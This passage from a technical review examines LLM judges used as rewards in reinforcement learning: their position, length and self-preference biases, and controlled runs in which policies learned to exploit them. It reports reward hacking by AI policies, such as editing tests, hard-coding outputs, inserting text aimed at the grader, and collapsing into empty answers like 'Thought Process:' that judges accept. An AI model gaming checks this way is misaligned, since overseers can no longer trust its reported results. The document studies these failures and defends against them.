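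In a later stage, the team used GPT-OSS-120B to grade repairs to faulty code, since most of the problems came without a working environment in which to run tests. The team excluded every prompt for which no answer scored above 0.5, because training on those made the run less stable. The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with test suites, so the model couldn't improve its results just by producing answers that a judge would score highly. The average success rate rose modestly, from 41.9 to 44.3 percent with a simple repair procedure and from 49.8 to 50.8 percent when the model worked as an agent.

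### One anchor answer for the whole group

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. The company trained two versions separately, one for work such as programming and one for conversation, and merged them by distillation. It trained the conversational version partly on rewards from a GenRM that compares each answer with a fixed "anchor" answer written by another model.

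This takes one call per answer, as NVIDIA's circle does, but the judge compares every answer to a prompt with the same anchor. It applies nine criteria, such as coverage, focus and tone, and picks one of five levels from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. The anchor and the policy's answer appear in the same order throughout a group, so a constant preference for one position cancels out.

Reflection AI tried two alternatives. In the first, the judge scored each answer on its own, and the rewards within each group covered only about a quarter of the possible range. The second used the judge's probabilities as the reward, which gave near-maximal rewards for tiny differences in quality, or for none. Bai and colleagues had the same problem in 2022. Comparing answers with an anchor works only if the anchor is good enough, however. Nearly every answer beat the weakest anchors from the start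 of training, and anchors from mid-sized models were no longer useful by the end.

In the first version of this recipe, chat quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second version, with stronger judges and anchors, levelled off early, and the third, with fixes for the exploits, kept improving to the end. Several things changed between versions, so it's unclear which change mattered most. Reflection AI also subtracted a penalty for long final answers, because its judge preferred them. Penalizing only the final answer wouldn't have solved NVIDIA's problem, which was growth in hidden reasoning.

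Reflection AI's main protection against a misleading judge was regular human ratings. Every two weeks, people rated answers from the newest checkpoints on 200 to 300 prompts, with five raters for each pair of answers. Raters cared most about coverage in the early, weaker checkpoints and more about focus as the policy improved, so a judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage.

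At the end of training, the company's automated evaluation predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a competing open model, in 56.5 percent of comparisons. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 percent. This agreement is better evidence than a benchmark score from another LLM, though it covers only one opponent and one finished model.

### Forecasting what a judge will reinforce

Reflection AI also worked out a way to predict which habits a reward will strengthen. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that show some behavior, such as heavy formatting, and let $g$ be how far those answers' rewards lie above the others', in units of the group's spread. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behavior, $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$, then

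$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $c$ is a constant that the company fitted on one finished run. A behavior with a positive $g$ spreads and one with a negative $g$ dies out. A few dozen scored groups at the start of training are enough to measure $g$ and $\pi$.

A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best reward among several attempts. Such forecasts let a team check a judge for bad incentives before committing to a long run. The company used them to design filters and reward changes meant to counter template-like answers.

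Rare behaviors are hard to catch early. A behavior found in 1 percent of answers has $\pi(1-\pi)$ of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one found in half of them, so its log-odds grow about 1/25 as fast at first. An exploit can therefore look harmless for a long time, and if it hasn't appeared at the start, nobody can measure its $g$.

### Beam's second judge

For programming and terminal tasks, Beam's first scorer is a set of automated tests. A policy can pass these without solving the task, for instance by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Reflection AI therefore sent every solution that passed its tests to a judge with a rubric for reward hacking. If the judge flagged a solution, the software set its correctness score to zero but kept its length penalty, so the solution received the same reward as one of equal length that failed the tests.

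In a group of eight solutions where four pass, one of them by cheating, all four get an advantage of +0.94 without the second judge, ignoring length. If the judge flags the cheating solution, that solution's advantage drops to −0.72 and those of the three honest solutions rise to +1.21. If the judge flags an honest solution by mistake, its advantage drops by the same amount.

This design is attractive because the judge can only reduce the reward. A policy that learns to fool the judge gets no more reward than the tests alone would have given, whereas a policy that fools a judge that awards points can be rewarded for worthless work. As in FAPO, failed solutions need no judge call.

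Office work, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, has no tests to run, so one judge inspects the files and scores them against a weighted rubric. The software converts the total to 1 if it reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. A second, "integrity" judge looks for shortcuts, such as claims without a source or text meant to influence the grader, and cuts the reward to zero if it finds one. Because the first judge awards points here, a trick that gets past both judges earns the full reward.

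Reflection AI revised the reward-hacking rubric during the run as the policy found new tricks. This is a practical response to exploits that no one could have predicted, but it changes the reward mid-training. A higher share of flagged solutions could mean that the policy is cheating more or that the new rubric catches more. Rollout times also varied widely, with a median of about 12 minutes and roughly 2 percent over an hour, so the judge could score solutions in the same group against different versions of the rubric. The company kept numbered versions of its criteria, which at least makes it possible to check.

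In another task, the company trained the policy to admit when it didn't know a fact, at first using five reward levels that separated confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, which was unreliable, and the policy learned to exploit this. The company then dropped the distinction and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the policy has a better than even chance of being right.

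### Where the judges ran

NVIDIA describes the servers that handled its checkable tasks but doesn't say where the judge ran during the GenRM stage. Yang and colleagues also omit this for the GenRM stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, although they specify that their code-testing server used 384 CPU cores and took 427 seconds per batch. A judge of 235 billion parameters almost certainly needed GPUs of its own, at least while it was scoring, but neither account makes clear whether it ran as a separate service or took turns with the policy on the same GPUs.

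vivo, a Chinese phone maker, is more specific. Its BlueLM-2.5-3B has only 2.9 billion parameters, so that it can run on a phone, but some of its reward models were far larger. For general chat quality, the company used a 70-billion-parameter model that returns a bare number. A GenRM scored rewritten texts and summaries on several qualities, such as relevance and accuracy, before giving an overall score. Rules handled mathematics and code. These rewards came on different scales, and vivo AI Lab relied on the advantage calculation to even them out.

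The training program sends requests to the reward models, which run as a separate service. Once a new reward model passes its validation tests, the system automatically deploys several copies. Each copy runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, so the operator can add or remove copies as demand changes. Each copy also registers with a naming service, which, like verl's router, lets the training program reach any running copy through one identifier. If that identifier doesn't include a version number, automatic deployment could change the judge, and so the rewards, during a run.

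vivo AI Lab argues that the stability and latency of this service directly affect training, but gives no measurement of what remote deployment gained, and no figures for how busy the judge GPUs were. The report does contain a speed-up of 1.32 times from asynchronous training. That came from letting some machines generate and score answers while others trained the policy, together with faster communication between them, so it isn't a measure of the remote reward models.

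Beam's reward-hacking judge also ran as a separate service, which Reflection AI could scale up without changing the trainer. The judge model stayed fixed while the policy changed. The company describes its judges only as "internally configured models", so an outside team can't repeat the experiment with the same judges.

The service could run in a "fail-closed" mode, in which a rollout fails if its request to the judge still fails after several retries. A solution that no judge has reviewed therefore can't earn a positive reward. This is safer when the judge is meant to catch cheating, because exploits would otherwise go undetected during an outage. The downside depends on whether the software drops a failed rollout or scores it as a wrong answer, which is unclear from the report.

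## Tests on fixed answers: what judges get wrong

A test on fixed answers measures a judge's errors separately from everything else that shapes a trained model. Researchers collect answers that people or programs have already labeled, run the judge on them and count how often it disagrees with the labels. Every judge scores the same answers, so the results are easy to compare.

### Four measures of a judge

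Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, can mislead when most answers deserve the same verdict. On a test set with 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a judge that accepts 165 of the right answers and five of the wrong ones has the same 90% accuracy as a judge that accepts everything.

| Judge | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 25% | 0.55 |
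| B | 90% | 100% | 0 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that the judge accepts. It matters in reinforcement learning because every false positive is a reward that the policy didn't earn. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the judge would reach by giving the same mix of verdicts at random. Judge A accepts 85 percent of the answers, and 90 percent of all the answers are right, so $p_e$ is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.78. Its kappa is (0.90 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.55. Judge B agrees with the labels no more often than chance, so its kappa is 0.

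The fourth measure, repeatability, is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same input again.

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three public test sets in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chat answers, the judges' accuracy was between 79 and 85 percent, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it. At the chance agreement of one third they give for this test, the judge with an accuracy of 0.849 would have a kappa of 0.77, but they report 0.51. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because the accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

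The choice of test matters as much as the measure. JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o (2024) was right on 67 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) on 96 percent, but the two were less than two points apart on MT-Bench, which tests chat preferences. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. A team that wants a judge for mathematics therefore learns little from a test of chat preferences.

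### Preference for a position

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges tended to pick whichever answer came first. Researchers now measure this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge names a different winner after the swap. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from one half. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders for 30 percent of pairs, and the second in both orders for 10 percent, has a flip rate of 40 percent. Its position bias is only 0.10 because the two kinds of flip partly cancel.

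In the tests by Norman and colleagues, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means that the order of the answers alone decided at least 38 percent of the pairs. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o. The judges ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so these figures may not apply to a judge that reasons first.

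Even fairly recent models can often change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that this happened on 25.3 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76.2 percent for the older Llama3-8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 when judges had to pick the better summary and could not declare a tie.

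*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges name a different winner when the same two answers swap places. The rate was 55.4 percent across four older families of open models, and 78.8 percent for Gemma 2. A judge that ignored the order and chose at random would name a different winner half the time, so a rate well above 50 percent means that position is deciding verdicts.

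Position seems to matter most when the judge has little else to base its choice on. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but JudgeBench wasn't the harder test for them, since they got about 96 percent of it right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can predict a flip from the judge's internal activations after it has seen only one order. In principle, a judge service that can read those activations could repeat only the comparisons likely to flip.

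The same model can favor different positions in different tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's order-dependent verdicts on summaries favored the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The size of the bias can also vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second summary 794 times and the first once, yet its position bias on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. Position bias evidently depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a team has to measure it with the prompt it will use in training.

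The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls and discards any real preference the judge had on the conflicting pairs. It can also change a judge's measured accuracy. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer, fell from 78.6 to 69.7 percent when the model had to be right in both orders.

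A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped matched the JudgeBench reference only 60 to 69 percent of the time. Verdicts that flipped matched it 47 to 51 percent of the time, close to the expected 50 percent, since a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other.

NVIDIA's circle of comparisons and Reflection AI's fixed order both cancel a constant bonus for one position, but neither fully cancels a position preference that is strong when two answers are close in quality and absent when one is clearly better.

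### Preference for length

Length bias was among the first errors researchers reported, and it may have shrunk. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict for all 21 judges. They compare this with much larger effects in work from 2023, but warn that they used one prompt and one way of measuring length. The correlation also doesn't account for differences in quality. A judge that overrates long answers could still show no correlation if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse.

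Experience from training is less reassuring than tests on fixed answers. In 2026, Reflection AI's judge preferred long answers, and the company had to subtract a penalty for them. This is plausibly because longer answers usually cover more, and coverage was one of the judge's criteria. During training, the policy can keep adding material until its answers are far longer than those in a typical test set.

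A second judge may miss a bias that it shares with the first. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy trained on a reward model whose scores often tracked length with one trained on a much smaller scorer that had learned from quality ratings. GPT-4 rated the two policies 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. Human evaluation found the first policy's answers overly verbose, and Li and colleagues think GPT-4's preference for length probably inflated its rating. Comparing answers of similar length, or asking people, would be a better check than adding another LLM.

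### Preference for the judge's own style or family

A judge may rank its own answers first because it is biased or because they are the best. Self-preference is hard to measure in large part because these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Awuni and colleagues had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge answers from all four. When they held the answers fixed and compared the judges, every family favored itself, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The Qwen judge, for example, gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent support against other families, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4 percent. Comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, but those scores closely tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

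Familiarity is a likely reason judges favor answers from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61 percent, though they don't treat this as proof of cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the idea with a task that removes writing style. Ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, and self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabeled. Judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

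Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is sensible, but the judge still sees the answer's style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and hiding the names removed only about 8 percent of this bias.

Judges can still favor their own output when the criteria are strict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass specific tests and compared the verdicts with the real test results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, so Qwen did not favor its own code. GPT-5 was 97 percent accurate overall, so its ratio of 20 probably compares small error rates. A likely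 cause of the bias is that a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it again when judging.

Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100 on a medical test with subjective criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced this bias on an instruction-following test but didn't remove it. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics did.

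Not every study finds that judges favor answers from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters on answers from three models and found that no family's self-preference differed significantly from zero after controlling for answer quality. Self-preference seems real but uneven, so a team can't assume that the amount measured for one judge or task applies to another.

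If a judge gives a fixed bonus to answers from one model family, the bonus cancels out within a GRPO group because all the answers come from the same policy. A preference for familiar text is a bigger problem, because it favors the answers most like the judge's own writing and would gradually push the policy toward that style. Mistakes that the judge and policy share are worse still, because the policy earns rewards for errors that a judge from another family might have caught.

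### Sensitivity to the prompt

Changing the judge's instructions can change its accuracy as much as changing the model. *CE-RM* (2026) tested Qwen3-Max first by having it score answers directly, then by having it write evaluation criteria from the question alone and apply the same criteria to every answer. The second method raised its score from 76.7 to 79.8 on RewardBench2 and from 79.8 to 83.0 on RM-Bench, but only from 90.0 to 90.6 on the easier RewardBench. A three-point gap between judges in different papers may therefore come from the prompts. Writing the criteria first also suits GRPO because the judge applies one standard to the whole group.

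The order of the options on a rating scale also affects the score a judge gives, even when it sees only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) estimates how much each position in a list of five scores affects the judge's choice, apart from the score printed there. The standard deviation of this effect was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, on a logarithmic scale. Moving a score to a position whose effect is one standard deviation higher would multiply its odds of being chosen by $e^{0.72}$, or about 2, for Gemma-3-27B and by 1.16 for GPT-OSS-120B.

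Some prompts produce verdicts that the software can't read. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to end its reply with A, B or "tie", and the parser failed on about 24 percent of the replies. In training, any of these failures could have become a false zero reward. Ayyagari switched to structured output, in which the serving software restricts the verdict to the allowed values. Checking for parsing failures takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it before measuring anything subtler.

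### Different verdicts on the same input

Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise in Relax's example, but it doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. Ayyagari sent identical comparisons to four judges ten times each, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent of its verdicts overall, but about 40 percent on the comparisons where its verdict varied at all, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was unstable.

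Ayyagari suggests, but didn't test, causes described in earlier work on model serving. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many requests together may change that order as the batch changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parameters a token reaches. These tiny differences can decide a verdict when the two options are almost equally likely. When a judge service's load fluctuates, its batches change, so a verdict could depend on which other answers arrived at the same moment.

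Random errors do less harm to training than consistent ones. If a judge reverses 5 percent of its yes-or-no verdicts at random, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.9, and the policy still learns to prefer the right ones. A judge that always overrates one kind of answer pushes the policy toward that kind in every batch.

Repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first answer would get the maximum repeatability score of 1. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for it, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias.

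### Answers with nothing in them

The errors described so far involve judges choosing between real answers. A failed training run in 2025 showed that a judge could also accept answers with no content.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that Su and colleagues had used, and it compared each answer with a reference. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, despite a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, and its entire answer to 94 percent of them was "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90 percent of the policy's answers correct.

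To find out how often judges accept answers with no content, one test paired ten such answers with every question in five test sets, which range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. Four of the answers were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, such as the word "Solution" in four languages. Each judge gave more than 180,000 verdicts, and every acceptance was a false positive because none of the ten answers solves anything.

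The average false-positive rates, in percent, were:

| Judge | Exam questions, many subjects | General reasoning | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | High-school mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
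| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half of the empty answers and Claude 4 accepted almost none. But Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter of them on the two harder mathematics sets, so a judge that rarely accepts empty answers on one set of questions can still accept many on another.

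An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal this error, because the 500 real answers it used came from a model that was trying to solve the problems. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o both agreed very well with human graders on those answers, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively.

Larger judges weren't consistently better at rejecting empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and good agreement on real answers, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its kappa of 0.10 made it useless as a judge.

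Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares its own solution, instead of the policy's answer, with the reference. When the two match, it accepts the policy's answer. If so, removing the question from the prompt should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. With this change, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning. The mathematics results fit the explanation well, though removing the question could also help for some other reason. Leaving it out is an easy protection when the answer is a number, but many other answers make no sense without the question.

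### Why reasoning and voting didn't fix it

Asking the judge to reason step by step, then taking the majority verdict of five attempts, had mixed results. Averaged over the five test sets, this lowered the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. On school arithmetic, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Reasoning can help a judge catch mistakes, but it can also lead the judge to solve the problem instead of comparing the answers.

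Voting helps only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts an empty answer with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt, a majority of five accepts it 16 percent of the time, but if the probability is 0.7, that rises to 84 percent. Liang and colleagues found that voting gave unstable gains on ordinary comparisons for an untrained Qwen3-4B judge.

### A repair with 20,000 examples

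For the repair, Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence as a bad answer, labeled NO. These sentences typically announce a plan, such as finding the average of some donations, without carrying it out. None of the ten test answers appeared among these sentences.

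A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1 percent of the empty answers on average. Its highest rate was 2.9 percent, for one of those answers on one test set. It also learned to reject lone punctuation marks, although the added examples were all sentences. It didn't become too strict with real answers. Its kappa with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge Su and colleagues trained without the added examples.

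However, that earlier judge accepted only 1.1 percent of the empty answers, while the same base model accepted 12.6 percent without any training as a judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to check answers at all. The 20,000 examples removed most of the remaining false acceptances, including those on general reasoning, where the earlier judge had accepted up to 11.5 percent of the empty answers.

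These results describe judges that are now old. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and Claude 4 from May 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer, and the newest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one kind. Quoting the 2025 rates as typical of current judges would therefore be wrong. But teams still use small or older models to save compute, and testing a judge on a handful of empty answers takes almost none.

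### The policy's answers change

A judge's overall error rate depends on the answers it receives. Sort them into classes, such as full solutions, unfinished solutions and empty phrases. If $e_c$ is the judge's error rate on class $c$ and $p_c(t)$ is that class's share of the policy's answers at training step $t$, the overall error rate is

$$E(t) = \sum_c p_c(t)\, e_c$$

A fixed test uses whatever mix of answers its designers collected. Training changes that mix and increases the share of any type of answer that earns undeserved rewards. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5 percent of real solutions and 70 percent of empty phrases. If one answer in 10,000 is an empty phrase, the overall error rate is 5.01 percent, and no ordinary test would detect the difference from 5 percent. If training raises that share to 94 percent, as in the collapsed run, the same judge has an error rate of 66 percent.

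Testing each class separately avoids part of this problem, but researchers have to think of the class first. Zhao and colleagues included empty phrases only because a policy had already collapsed into writing them. Lyu and colleagues point out that testing which answers the judge accepts doesn't measure how often the policy produces them.

A team can keep its test current by sampling answers from the policy during training and having people label them. Reflection AI's human ratings of new checkpoints every two weeks served this purpose. Random samples will still miss rare answers, so it makes sense to add the answers the judge scored highest, which are the most likely to have undeserved rewards.

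## Controlled training runs: which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

A judge's error does harm only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that triggers it, and tests on fixed answers can't measure how often that happens. Researchers therefore train the same policy several times and change one thing between runs, such as the judge.

Lyu and colleagues used such runs to test a way of predicting, before training begins, which pattern a policy will exploit first. They multiply the rate at which the policy produces a pattern by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern, and call the product the pattern's exposure. The policy should first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, because that pattern earns the most undeserved rewards in the first steps. GRPO then makes it more common, so it earns still more.

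One of their runs shows how exposure and the false-positive rate can rank patterns differently. The policy's outputs contained two bad patterns: claims that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and claims that theorems proved the answer correct, without the proof.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Undeserved rewards per 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
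| Claim of advanced algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 1.30% | 3.3 |
| Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 0.53% | 1.4 |

The judge accepts answers that claim a proof more often than answers that claim advanced algorithms, so a test of the judge alone would single out the proof claim. But the policy claims advanced algorithms 3.6 times as often as it claims a proof. With 256 answers in each training step, claiming advanced algorithms should earn about 3.3 undeserved rewards per step at the start, compared with 1.4 for claiming a proof. The policy began to exploit the advanced-algorithms claim at step 60 and never exploited the proof claim.

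### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

These experiments trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The 14 patterns included lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages, bare claims of correctness, and "Thought process:", the phrase that came to dominate the responses in the collapsed run of 2025.

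Before training, Lyu and colleagues tested one example of each pattern on 471 problems with seven judges. xVerify-0.5B, a small model trained to check answers, accepted each example on at most 0.4 percent of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was vulnerable only to "{", which it accepted on 84.7 percent. Exact wording also mattered, since an example's false-positive rate could differ from its pattern's average by up to 67 percentage points. Even so, the six judges they measured on the policy's ordinary answers were 93 to 99 percent accurate.

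The policy wrote these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one version, 1.2 percent for another and 4.0 percent for the third. This design separates how often the policy writes a pattern from how often the judge accepts it.

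The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four paired one of four judges with one of three versions of the policy, on either hard or easy prompts. Nine tested the other three judges on hard prompts, and three were controls without planted patterns. A prompt counted as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

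### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern and the rate at which the policy produces it. That first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it had the highest value for neither rate.

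Exposure has a much smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate. Judges' static accuracy did worse than chance, at 37.9 percent, because the policy exploited some of the more accurate judges.

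The main runs are somewhat artificial, since patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six later runs are a better test. For these, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six, including the run in the table. The false-positive rate predicted the wrong pattern in four of them, and the rate of production did so in the other two.

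Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy first learned to answer "{", which the judge accepted on 69 percent of problems, then switched to "Thought process:", which it accepted on 86 percent. A pattern with low exposure and a high false-positive rate can take over later, as long as the policy still writes it occasionally. A team that repairs only the most exposed pattern could leave a more rewarding one in place.

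Other experiments also suggest that whether a policy exploits a scoring error depends on both how often it triggers the error at the start of training and how much reward it gains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scoring errors, describes arithmetic tasks in which researchers made the scorer reward certain trigger words. The loss of accuracy tracked how often the policy used a trigger at the start, multiplied by the advantage it gained from using it. Rewarding the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, but the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

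Training runs also confirm that a policy can tolerate many random errors. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter policy's final mathematics score from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But tolerance varies by model, and a Llama policy collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were wrong.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

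All 12 cases of exploitation happened on hard prompts. The advantage formula explains much of this. Let $q$ be the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts. The mean reward is then $q$, and an accepted answer lies $1-q$ above it. The sample variance is $8q(1-q)/7$, so an accepted answer gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A lone accepted answer again gets 2.47, but if the judge accepts six, each gets only 0.54. On a hard prompt, most genuine attempts fail, so an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one rewarded. On an easy prompt, the judge also accepts several correct answers, so the empty answer gets less.

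In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard prompts and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted exploit a value of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some researchers propose dropping, the values would be about 0.8 on hard prompts and less than 0.4 on easy ones.

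A smaller advantage alone would only slow exploitation down, but the answers that the judge rejects matter too. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where FPR is its false-positive rate and $q_0$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60 percent of the time. On hard prompts with $q_0 = 0.2$, the average advantage is 0.4/0.4, or +1.0. On easy prompts with $q_0 = 0.64$, it is −0.04/0.48, or about −0.08. Training therefore spreads the pattern on hard prompts and slowly removes it on easy ones, where solving the problem pays better than cheating.

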